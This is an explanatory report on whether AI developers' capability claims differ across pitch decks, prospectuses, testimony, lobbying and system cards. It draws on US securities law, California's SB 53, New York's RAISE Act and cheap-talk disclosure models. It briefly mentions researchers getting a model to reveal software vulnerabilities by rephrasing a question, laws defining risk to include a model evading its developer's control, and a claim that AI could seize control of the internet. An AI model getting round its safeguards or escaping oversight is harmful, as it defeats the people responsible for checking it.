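# Do AI companies describe their models' capabilities differently to investors, regulators and safety audiences?

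## The documents, their audiences and the law that applies to each

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) describe the same models to several audiences. They tell investors how the models will make money, lawmakers how a proposed rule would affect the companies, and safety researchers which dangerous tasks the models can carry out. All of these descriptions contain capability claims, statements about what a model can or cannot do, now or by a stated date. If the claims conflict, at least one audience has been given inaccurate information, and that audience may be a government. California and New York have both passed laws that rely mostly on the companies' own testing and reporting.

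In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise suggested to the public that the car had stopped on impact and didn't mention the dragging. Federal and state rules required it to tell regulators what had happened, but the public learned the full story only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let key claims proceed after comparing Cruise's public account with the regulatory record. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, the lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) expect AI developers to face the same problem, because new laws require them to produce more records for more audiences.

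### The documents

| Document | Main readers | What the company uses it for | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fundraising material (pitch decks, financial forecasts) | Venture funds, large institutions, wealthy individuals | Selling shares before the company is on a stock exchange | No, unless it leaks |
| Registration statement (Form S-1), which contains the prospectus | Buyers of the new shares, after review by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Selling shares to the public for the first time | Yes, though early drafts can be confidential |
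| Annual report (Form 10-K) and earnings call | Shareholders and analysts | Reporting results, risks and outlook | Yes |
| Testimony | A committee of Congress or a state legislature | Answering lawmakers' questions | Usually |
| Lobbying paper | Lawmakers, their staff, government agencies | Arguing for or against a rule | Sometimes |
| System card | Safety researchers, customers, journalists, regulators | Reporting a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually on release | Yes, sometimes with redactions |
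| Confidential report to a regulator | A state office | Summarising risks or reporting an incident | No |

The system card is based on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A framework usually names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Much of a system card is therefore about whether the model has reached a threshold, and readers may find little in it about how useful the model is at work.

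### When two descriptions differ

A difference between two documents can be a contradiction, an omission, a difference of emphasis or a change of view. In a contradiction, the two statements cannot both be true, as when a company tells investors that its model completes a task without human help and tells a regulator that staff step in on most runs. An omission leaves one audience without a fact that another audience has. Cruise, for example, did not tell the public that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A difference of emphasis gives everyone the same facts in a different order and at different length. A change of view happens when, for example, a company judges a model harmless after testing it in March and revises that judgment after harder tests in June.

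Telling these apart requires a matched comparison, which here means comparing what one company told different audiences about the same model and ability at about the same time. The comparison must hold five things constant.

Statements to different audiences can be compared only if they refer to the same model, ability and period. Companies often have a stronger model in-house than the one they sell, and an executive who talks about "our systems" may mean either. A model that writes good code may still be unable to run a research project. A few months can separate two generations of models, and a forecast for 2028 does not conflict with a test result from 2026.

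Whether a term has a published definition can affect how a court treats it. Cruise's executives had called their cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy", and the company argued in court that the terms were interchangeable. According to Pao and colleagues, the court disagreed. Level 4 is a grade in a published engineering taxonomy, so the judge could measure Cruise's statements against it. The court did not fault "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. Many terms that AI developers use, such as "autonomous" and "expert-level", have no comparable taxonomy.

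The last condition is whether safeguards were on. When a company writes that a model "does not" help with a weapon, it may mean the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocks the answer. Customers use the filtered model, while safety testers often test a version without filters.

Different departments write these documents under different laws, and those laws explain much of the difference in tone. Even a difference that remains after all five checks therefore doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

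### What securities law asks of each document

The broadest rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which applies to the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private funding round. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the total mix of information.

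A fraud suit under this rule requires a culpable state of mind as well as a falsehood. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restated the test for state of mind in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). The speaker must have intended to deceive or acted with "deliberate recklessness", an extreme departure from ordinary care where the danger of misleading buyers was so obvious that the speaker must have known of it. In their complaint, shareholders must set out facts that make such intent or recklessness at least as compelling an explanation as any innocent one.

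Two features of the rule favour companies that speak vaguely or keep quiet. Companies have no general duty to disclose everything material, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not violate the half-truth clause. Courts also excuse puffery, reasoning that investors know to discount an executive's optimism. A chief executive therefore runs little risk by calling a model "transformative", but more by telling investors that it completes 80% of a named test without help, because a court can check that claim.

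Rule 10b-5 is most of the federal disclosure law that applies to a private funding round. When all the buyers are institutions or wealthy individuals, the SEC does not specify what the pitch deck must contain, and the company does not have to list the risks.

Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a registration statement to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over any material untruth in the document, or the omission of any material fact that the rules required, without having to prove intent. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute", even for innocent misstatements. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Its main defences are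 that the share price fell for some other reason or that the buyer already knew the truth.

The law treats opinions more leniently than statements of fact. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a sincere opinion that turns out wrong is not an untrue statement of fact, although it can still mislead if the company hides facts about how it reached the opinion. This is one reason so many sentences in prospectuses begin with "we believe".

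Forecasts fall under separate rules, which favour companies that already report to the SEC. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from liability to private plaintiffs if the company attached meaningful cautionary language to the forecast or did not actually know the forecast was false. But Congress limited this protection to companies that already report to the SEC, and excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Microsoft, Google and Meta can therefore rely on the statute when they predict on an earnings call what their models will do in two years, but a private developer cannot if it makes the same prediction to investors or in its first prospectus. An older court doctrine gives some protection to forecasts with specific warnings, but a careful lawyer will still cut the developer's prediction or qualify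 it heavily.

Publicity rules also sharply limit what a company can say before a listing. Section 5 of the 1933 act forbids a company to offer shares before it files its registration statement, and the SEC has long treated publicity that stirs up interest in an offering as a possible offer. A company may publish a bare notice under Rule 135. When Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, it gave no share count or price and described none of its models. The SEC does let companies sound out large institutional investors in private and keep releasing routine factual information meant for customers. A system card with test results probably fits the second exception better than an executive's interview about where AI will be in 2030. Executives' silence before a listing is therefore almost no evidence of what they think of their models. SEC chairman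 Paul Atkins wants to rewrite these "gun-jumping" rules, which have not been updated for more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

### Risks that have already happened

A company seems likely to be frank about its models' dangerous abilities in its risk factors. How much a reader can learn from them depends on two appeals court rulings about privacy.

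In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private information for three years, and an internal memo warned of the consequences of disclosure. Alphabet, Google's parent, had cautioned in its annual report that privacy concerns could damage its reputation. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the bug. The Ninth Circuit held that shareholders had a plausible case, because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead when the company knows it already has. Alphabet objected that the bug had been fixed, but the court said that three years of exposure still mattered in a business built on trust. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal, which asked whether risk factors must cover past events as well as future ones.

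Judges McKeown and Bumatay (2023), in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.*, disagreed about how far that principle reaches. Facebook had told investors in a February 2017 filing that improper access to user data "could" harm its business. The shareholders alleged that Facebook had by then known for over a year that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. McKeown, writing for the majority, thought the statement could mislead investors because it presented as purely hypothetical something that had already occurred, even if nobody yet knew how badly Facebook's reputation would suffer. Bumatay dissented, arguing that Facebook never claimed in the filing to be free of significant breaches, and that the shareholders had not shown that it knew of any harm to its business at the time.

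The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but then dismissed it without a decision, so the majority's view stands. It binds federal courts in California and Washington state, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have their headquarters. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had reached the opposite conclusion in an unpublished opinion. Both western rulings came before any trial, with the judges assuming that the shareholders' allegations were true. In 2026, the trial judge in the Northern District of California let the claims about the original misuse of data proceed (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Facebook had argued that it made no sense to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge rejected this argument because such filings exist to inform the market.

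Applied to AI, the rulings mean that a developer should not warn that its models "could" help criminals if it knows of a serious case in which they did. Within about a week of the Alphabet ruling, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* offered companies an easier option than full disclosure, advising them to consider a disclaimer that listing a risk does not mean it has yet to materialise. Such a disclaimer may or may not satisfy a court, but it makes the risk section worse evidence about a model, because an outsider cannot tell whether "our models could help attackers" refers to an incident the company has recorded or to an item on a lawyer's checklist.

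The SEC may loosen the duty further. Corso reports in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026) that Atkins has suggested shielding companies from some shareholder suits over not reporting how highly publicised events affected them.

### AI washing

So far, authorities have used these laws mainly against AI washing, which means overstating to investors or customers what a company's AI does. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI abilities they could not substantiate. One of them had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor", as Weiner recounts in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming* (2026). Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000.

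In a case involving far more money, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. The SEC also sued him. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from private investors by promising that AI completed purchases in the app without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Companies have a lot of freedom in what they put in a pitch deck, but fraud law still applies to it.

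Shareholders have since brought many suits of their own. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% on 2024 and 129% on 2023, so most of the increase since 2023 came in 2024. Weiner cites another count of 51 over five years, most of them alleging overstated abilities, and notices that the parties in early cases argued about whether the AI existed, while in newer cases it does exist and investors dispute whether it improves the business.

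None of these cases is closely relevant to the large developers. Delphia, Global Predictions and Nate were all accused of claiming technology that they did not have. A company that told investors too little about its model's capabilities would seldom face shareholder complaints, unless those undisclosed capabilities later caused an accident and the share price fell.

### Testimony and lobbying

Witnesses who lie to Congress can be prosecuted under two federal statutes. The perjury statute applies to witnesses under oath who willfully state something material that they do not believe to be true. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code applies even without an oath and punishes knowing and willful falsehoods with up to five years in prison. It covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, chiefly a committee's investigation or review and certain administrative papers.

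Neither law covers half-truths well. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out a perjury conviction over an answer that was literally true but misleading, reasoning that the questioner should have pressed for a direct reply. If a senator asks whether a company's models can do the work of its engineers, and the chief executive describes how much the engineers enjoy using them, the answer is evasive but hardly perjury, whereas an equivalent omission in a prospectus could bring a lawsuit.

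But investors listen to hearings too. The Northern District of California's list of statements still at issue in the Facebook case includes Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Senate and House committees in April 2018 that users had control over their information, and the company's written answers to Congress. The shareholders allege that his testimony also misled the market. Executives of publicly traded AI companies should expect shareholders to use their testimony in the same way.

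Companies have the most legal freedom when they lobby. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to a railroad publicity campaign against truckers, even though the campaign had used deception. The Lobbying Disclosure Act makes companies report what they spent and which bills they discussed, but they don't have to show that their arguments were accurate. Section 1001 applies broadly to the executive branch, so a knowing falsehood in a paper for the Commerce Department can be a crime, while the same sentence in a memo to a senator's office usually falls outside the statute. Most lobbying claims about AI are predictions, such as that a bill would drive developers abroad, and these are hard to prove false when the company makes them.

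### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

System cards began as a voluntary practice, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gave them a legal role. The law applies to "frontier developers", who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system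 card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them where it can and keep the full text for five years.

"Catastrophic risk" is a narrow term. In New York's version, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A system card that covers only these risks can therefore meet the legal requirements while omitting almost everything an investor cares about.

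California has a separate reporting rule for models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators amended it to require confidential summaries instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

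SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Another late amendment exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a separate amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

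Read literally, this California ban covers statements about catastrophic risk in pitch decks, earnings calls, interviews and lobbying papers, as well as in the documents that the act requires. A company that exaggerated its model's danger to impress lawmakers would be making a misleading statement, just as one that understated the danger would. It is unclear how courts would reconcile the ban with the protection for lobbying.

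The ban will probably discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. A contributor to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, raises this objection, reasoning that saying nothing is the safest choice. The good-faith exemption only partly answers it. A large developer must still publish its summaries, but nothing requires its chief executive to speak candidly in interviews, and the company's lawyers now have another reason to advise against it.

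The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies much of California's SB 53. It begins by stating that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient", and calls for standardised disclosure. It requires the same public framework and transparency report, and similar confidential summaries about internal use, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. Some duties are stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated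 at least partly in the state, while California set no explicit limit of that kind.

New York's ban on misleading statements matches California's, including the good-faith exemption. It covers more than the reports that go to the regulator, although Pao and colleagues describe it as a rule about those reports. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the penalty clause names only large developers. The act specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage and gives private parties no right to sue, so investors who feel deceived have to rely on securities law.

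Under Section 11, buyers can recover losses measured from the price they paid, and in an offering worth tens of billions of dollars those losses could reach billions. State penalties for a false statement about catastrophic risk are at most a few million dollars. A company that spends its legal budget rationally will therefore check its prospectus much more carefully than its system card.

### How an honest company comes to sound inconsistent

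Suppose a developer has two models. In the company's own tests, the one on sale completes 60 out of 100 day-long programming tasks, and a newer one, still in-house, completes 75.

In its pitch deck for private investors, the company gives the figure of 60 and predicts 90 within a year. As it prepares to list its shares, its executives stop making the prediction in interviews. The prospectus repeats the 60, introduces the company's hopes with "we believe", and describes over many pages how the model might fail, lose to a competitor or cause harm. A year after the listing, the company makes the prediction again on an earnings call, after a cautionary statement.

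In the system card, the company reports that the model has not reached its threshold for catastrophic risk, and it blacks out some test details. When a senator asks whether the model can replace programmers, the chief executive answers "not today", thinking of the 40 tasks it failed. The company's lobbyists argue that a rule written for dangerous models should not apply to this one. The state office receives a summary of the risks from the in-house model, which nobody else outside the company has heard of.

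None of these statements is false. The pitch deck and the risk factors sound as if they came from different companies, but the difference in tone follows from the safe harbour, Item 105 and Section 11. The senator's answer and the pitch deck differ on date, and the system card measures a different ability from either. The report on the in-house model concerns a different model.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to put all their statements about AI through one review and use one vocabulary, which would remove some accidental contradictions. They also recommend plain, non-technical language in public, because a court can less easily measure it against a definition. But the vaguer a public claim is, the harder it is to compare with a test result in a system card. Outsiders cannot see the confidential summaries, so only the California and New York offices that receive them could check whether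 they agree with a prospectus.

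## Why a company might describe one model in several ways

An AI company wants different things from its audiences, so the same fact about a model can help it with one and hurt it with another. Investors fund capable models, governments may restrict them, and rivals may work faster if they learn they are behind. Safety researchers care less about how capable a model is than about whether the company is candid about it.

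The simplest prediction is that companies will exaggerate their models' capabilities to investors and understate them to regulators. Economists have studied speakers with two audiences since the 1980s, and their theoretical work shows when this prediction holds, when it fails, and when listeners can still learn something from what is said.

### What each audience rewards

Share prices respond to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted US companies by how strongly their shares had been moving with AI. In the three trading days around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the most exposed companies' shares outperformed those of the least exposed by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around releases by other developers. These figures measure how shares across the stock market reacted to whole releases, so they don't show how much a developer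 would gain by exaggerating a model's capabilities.

Governments can take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, writes that media reports traced the order to Amazon researchers who got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares as the leader of the business AI market. The two claims are compatible, even though they look like the simple prediction at work, because a company can lead a market with a model whose bug-finding is ordinary. Dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the ability normal for any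 model built to write secure code.

Rivals watch for signs of progress. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough (cited in Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

Safety researchers have less direct power, but a developer needs to hire and keep them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that while lawyers were preparing Anthropic's listing, one of its researchers quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. A company that seems to hide dangerous results risks more such departures, so it has a reason to admit some weaknesses in its system cards.

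### Warnings that also advertise

The simple prediction fails most obviously when a company warns the public about its own product. A model that can find security holes in the world's software is both dangerous and valuable, so warning governments about the danger also tells investors about the value. OpenAI's chief executive had this in mind when he called Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". In a letter in the prospectus, quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's founders wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is both a warning and a sales pitch. The same article recalls a warning from a month earlier that a company seeking only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to volunteer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said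 that AI might be only six to 12 months away from directing a swarm of agents able to seize control of the whole internet.

A company may also want regulation, provided that it binds everyone. In the model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for them all, its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary pledge therefore achieves little unless it binds every lab. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would have to persuade lawmakers to restrain its competitors too, which would require convincing them that the models are powerful. A company with no interest in safety might say the same things if it expected the rule to hurt smaller rivals more than itself.

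*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) predicts that businesses will generally tend to talk more about AI risk in public, and that public authorities will tend to talk less about it because officials fear looking alarmist or hostile to business. It cites Anthropic as an example, since the company warns of catastrophe while presenting its own safety framework as a model for the industry.

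But there is little evidence that such warnings bring in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment and interest, which then led more people to worry. This is a simpler explanation than the common charge that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Warnings can also put investors off. After the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

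### Cheap talk with two audiences

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when such talk can still inform anyone. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in, but two listeners do not. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. The speaker cares about both listeners' choices and sometimes wants a listener to choose the wrong action.

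Listeners can rely on the speaker only if the speaker never gains by lying. When the speaker talks to one listener in private, honesty must leave the speaker at least as well off as lying, whichever of the two states is true. When both listeners hear the same statement, only the speaker's total gain or loss matters, so a gain from being honest with one listener can outweigh a loss from being honest with the other.

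This example uses invented numbers. A lab is either strong or weak, and only the lab knows which. If investors believe it is strong, they provide funding that is worth 5 to a strong lab but 2 to a weak one, because a weak lab has fewer good ways to spend it. If regulators believe it is strong, they impose a restriction that costs either kind of lab 3.

| | Funding if investors believe "strong" | Restriction if regulators believe "strong" | Net result of a believed public claim to be strong |
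|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lab | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Weak lab | +2 | −3 | −1 |

In private meetings, both kinds of lab tell investors "strong" to get funding and tell regulators "weak" to avoid restriction. Because each audience hears the same claim whatever the truth, sensible listeners ignore it and act on what they already believed. Anyone with transcripts of both meetings could prove that the lab had contradicted itself, but still wouldn't know whether it was strong.

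Now suppose the lab must make one public statement. A strong lab gains 2 by saying "strong". A weak lab would lose 1 by saying "strong", so it says "weak". Both audiences learn the truth, which neither could have learned from private statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

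The public claim is informative here only because the restriction's cost is between 2 and 5. If it cost less than 2, both kinds of lab would claim to be strong, and if it cost more than 5, both would claim to be weak. If the restriction held back rivals so much that either kind of lab would welcome it, both would tell every audience that they were strong. A matched comparison would then find the claims perfectly consistent, even though they wouldn't show which labs were strong.

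Public speech can also destroy information, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In a variant of the example, investors test the model after they have paid. A weak lab that claimed to be strong would be found out and lose 1, while a strong lab gains 2 from its funding, so investors can believe what either kind of lab tells them in private. If regulators listen in, a strong lab that tells the truth gains 2 from the investors but loses 3 from the restriction, so it stops saying that it is strong and the investors learn nothing. In general, this happens when a speaker would be honest with one audience in private, but in at least one state would lose more by being honest with the other audience than it gains with the first.

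If there are only two possible types of speaker, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types and found cases where the speaker can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. Real labs come in more than two types, so making companies say everything in public would not always make them more informative.

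Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, and the predictions held up fairly well. The students played games for money as speakers and listeners. In the mutual-discipline game, speakers told the truth 43% of the time to one listener in private and 63% to the other, but 94% when both were listening. In the subversion game, adding a second listener cut truth-telling from 97% to 80%. The theory had predicted 50%, which would make the message no more informative than a coin toss, so some speakers stayed honest even when honesty didn't pay.

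Listeners made more mistakes than speakers. In the private versions of the mutual-discipline game, they believed more than 80% of messages, although the messages carried almost no information. In another game, the presence of one listener kept the speaker honest 92% of the time, but the other listener believed only 17% of messages, seemingly because he considered only his own conflict with the speaker. These errors tended to fade with experience. A regulator could make either mistake, by trusting what a company says in a private briefing or by dismissing a public claim that the company could not fake without hurting itself with investors.

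### When the audience can check

Much of a system card is verifiable disclosure rather than cheap talk. The developer publishes test results with evidence others can check, so it can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If publishing had no downside, readers would assume the worst of a company that stayed silent. The company with the best result would publish it, then the best of the remaining companies would publish to avoid being taken for average, and so on until only the company with the worst result had a reason to withhold it.

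*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) compares two classic explanations of why companies still withhold information. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee. If a firm's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent. This is because investors value a silent firm at 0.1, the average for silent firms, and a firm worth 0.2 would also have 0.1 left after paying the auditor.

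In Wagenhofer's 1990 model, disclosure is free, but a competitor also sees it and attacks any firm it believes is worth more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an attack costs the firm 0.5. In one equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), firms worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and so do firms worth between 0.7 and 0.9. Silent firms are worth 0.4 on average, so the competitor doesn't attack them. A firm worth 0.8 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 0.3, less than the 0.4 it is valued at if silent. A firm worth 0.95 publishes because it keeps 0.45 even after an attack. In another equilibrium, every firm publishes.

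The same reasoning applies to AI developers, with a regulator that restricts strong models in place of the competitor. A company that publishes nothing about an ability may have a poor model, or it may have a fairly good one and want to avoid attention.

### Why advanced labs may warn less

In Ding's model, which combines these ideas, a lab tests its AI system and may obtain checkable evidence of a dangerous ability. The lab also privately knows whether it has reached an important research milestone. It can publish a warning, which proves the danger but does not directly reveal whether the lab has reached the milestone, or keep quiet. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, for instance by patching software.

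When a company warns of a danger it has found, rival labs read the warning too. Advanced labs find dangers more often, so the warning suggests that the company is ahead. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Proof of the danger makes rushing riskier, but learning that it is behind makes rushing more profitable if the rival can still catch up.

The following numbers are again invented:

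- q = 0.6 is the share of labs with a dangerous finding that are advanced.
- u = 0.4 is the rival's threshold. It speeds up if it puts the chance that the sender is advanced above this, and is indifferent at exactly 0.4.
- b = 1.4 is what a lab gains by warning, including the protection it gets from better defences and any outside reward.
- K_H = 2 and K_L = 1 are what an advanced lab and a less advanced lab lose if the rival speeds up.
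- C = 4 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each lab's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4.

If the rival ignored warnings, 35% of each kind of lab would warn, because 1.4 is 35% of 4. Advanced labs would then send 60% of the warnings, which is above the threshold, so the rival should speed up. But if the rival sped up after every warning, an advanced lab would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4. No advanced lab would warn, so the rival would be speeding up in response to labs that were not ahead. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after only some warnings.

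Ding calculates how often from the value b† (read "b-dagger"), the gain from warning at which the rival would respond every time:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

The rival speeds up after half of warnings (b/b† = 1.4/2.8). An advanced lab therefore expects to lose 1 by warning and warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.4, which is true of 10% of such labs. A less advanced lab expects to lose 0.5 and warns if its cost is below 0.9, which is true of 22.5%. The chance that a warning came from an advanced lab is 0.6 × 0.10 / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.225), or 0.4. This equals the rival's threshold, so the rival has no reason to speed up more or less often.

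Given the same evidence, advanced labs warn less than half as often as other labs, only because they have more to lose. Every published warning is true, but anyone who treats the warnings as a fair sample of dangerous findings will be misled, because advanced labs make 60% of those findings and issue only 40% of the warnings.

A government might respond by paying labs to report. If a subsidy raises b to 1.8, the reporting rates rise to 12.9% and 28.9%, but the rival now speeds up after 64% of warnings. The share of warnings from advanced labs stays at 40%. An official who looked only at the published reports would see more reports from the same mix of labs, but would not see that the rival was speeding up more often.

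In the model, a confidential channel works better than the subsidy. Suppose that, without the subsidy, a lab can also report to defenders in secret. A secret report gains the lab only 1.0, because it reaches fewer defenders. The rival then speeds up after 20% of public warnings. Advanced labs report 25% of their findings, with a little over half of those reports made in public, and less advanced labs report 30%, all in public. Both kinds of lab report more than before.

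Ding also finds that warnings make accidents less likely when labs receive no outside reward for giving them. A lab would itself suffer in an accident, so it would warn only if the added protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. Large rewards can reverse this. In Ding's own numerical example, which uses different values, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points when the reward is 4 but raise it by 0.08 points when the reward is 7. Adding a confidential channel at the lower reward produces a fall of 0.16 points.

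These results hold only if the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage the rival. Real announcements also tend to include benchmark scores, which show progress directly. Ding leaves these out to isolate what a warning reveals on its own. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos changed OpenAI's release schedule.

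Disclosure by every lab may have the opposite effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow down to the coordinated pace if all of them publish their capability findings at once, because they then work from one shared frontier. In practice labs publish late and keep some research private, so the full effect is unlikely.

### Real companies and real audiences

Both models treat the audiences as more separate than they are in the AI industry. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. It also sells competing models, and according to the reports that Roytburg cites, it took its researchers' findings about Fable to the White House. What Anthropic tells Amazon as an investor can therefore reach a rival and a regulator. Shareholders have also used testimony to Congress, including Mark Zuckerberg's, in lawsuits. A company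 that expects its audiences to compare what it tells them will probably avoid flat contradictions and rely on omissions and vague wording. It may also publish information early, before it leaks, as some managers do in a model by Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022).

Companies also usually face consequences for what they say. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which matters to a company that must deal with the same investors and officials next year, and securities law makes some false statements very expensive.

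The theoretical models also treat the company as a single person with one set of beliefs. In practice, salespeople write the pitch deck, lawyers write the risk factors and researchers write the system card. They may disagree about the AI model or never have read each other's work. The researcher who resigned and the founders who signed the letter to investors all worked for Anthropic. Two of a company's documents can therefore conflict without anyone having planned it.

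Sincere belief is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A founder who thinks AI will be enormously powerful and could be catastrophic will tell investors it is valuable, lawmakers it needs rules, and safety researchers it is dangerous. A founder who believed none of this might make the same three statements to raise money and burden competitors. People also tend to believe what benefits them financially, and in that case even the person who holds the belief can't fully separate it from strategy.

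Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as strategic. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company, even though its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. Convention could explain that omission. SEC rules require companies to disclose risks to the investment, and a company that followed them without any strategic aim would leave out much the same things.

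### Telling strategy, convention and belief apart

No single difference between two documents can settle which explanation is right, but the three lead to different patterns over time and across companies.

| What to compare | Strategy | Document conventions | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a claim changes | When money or a law is at stake, without new test results | When the type of document changes | After new evidence, for all audiences at about the same time |
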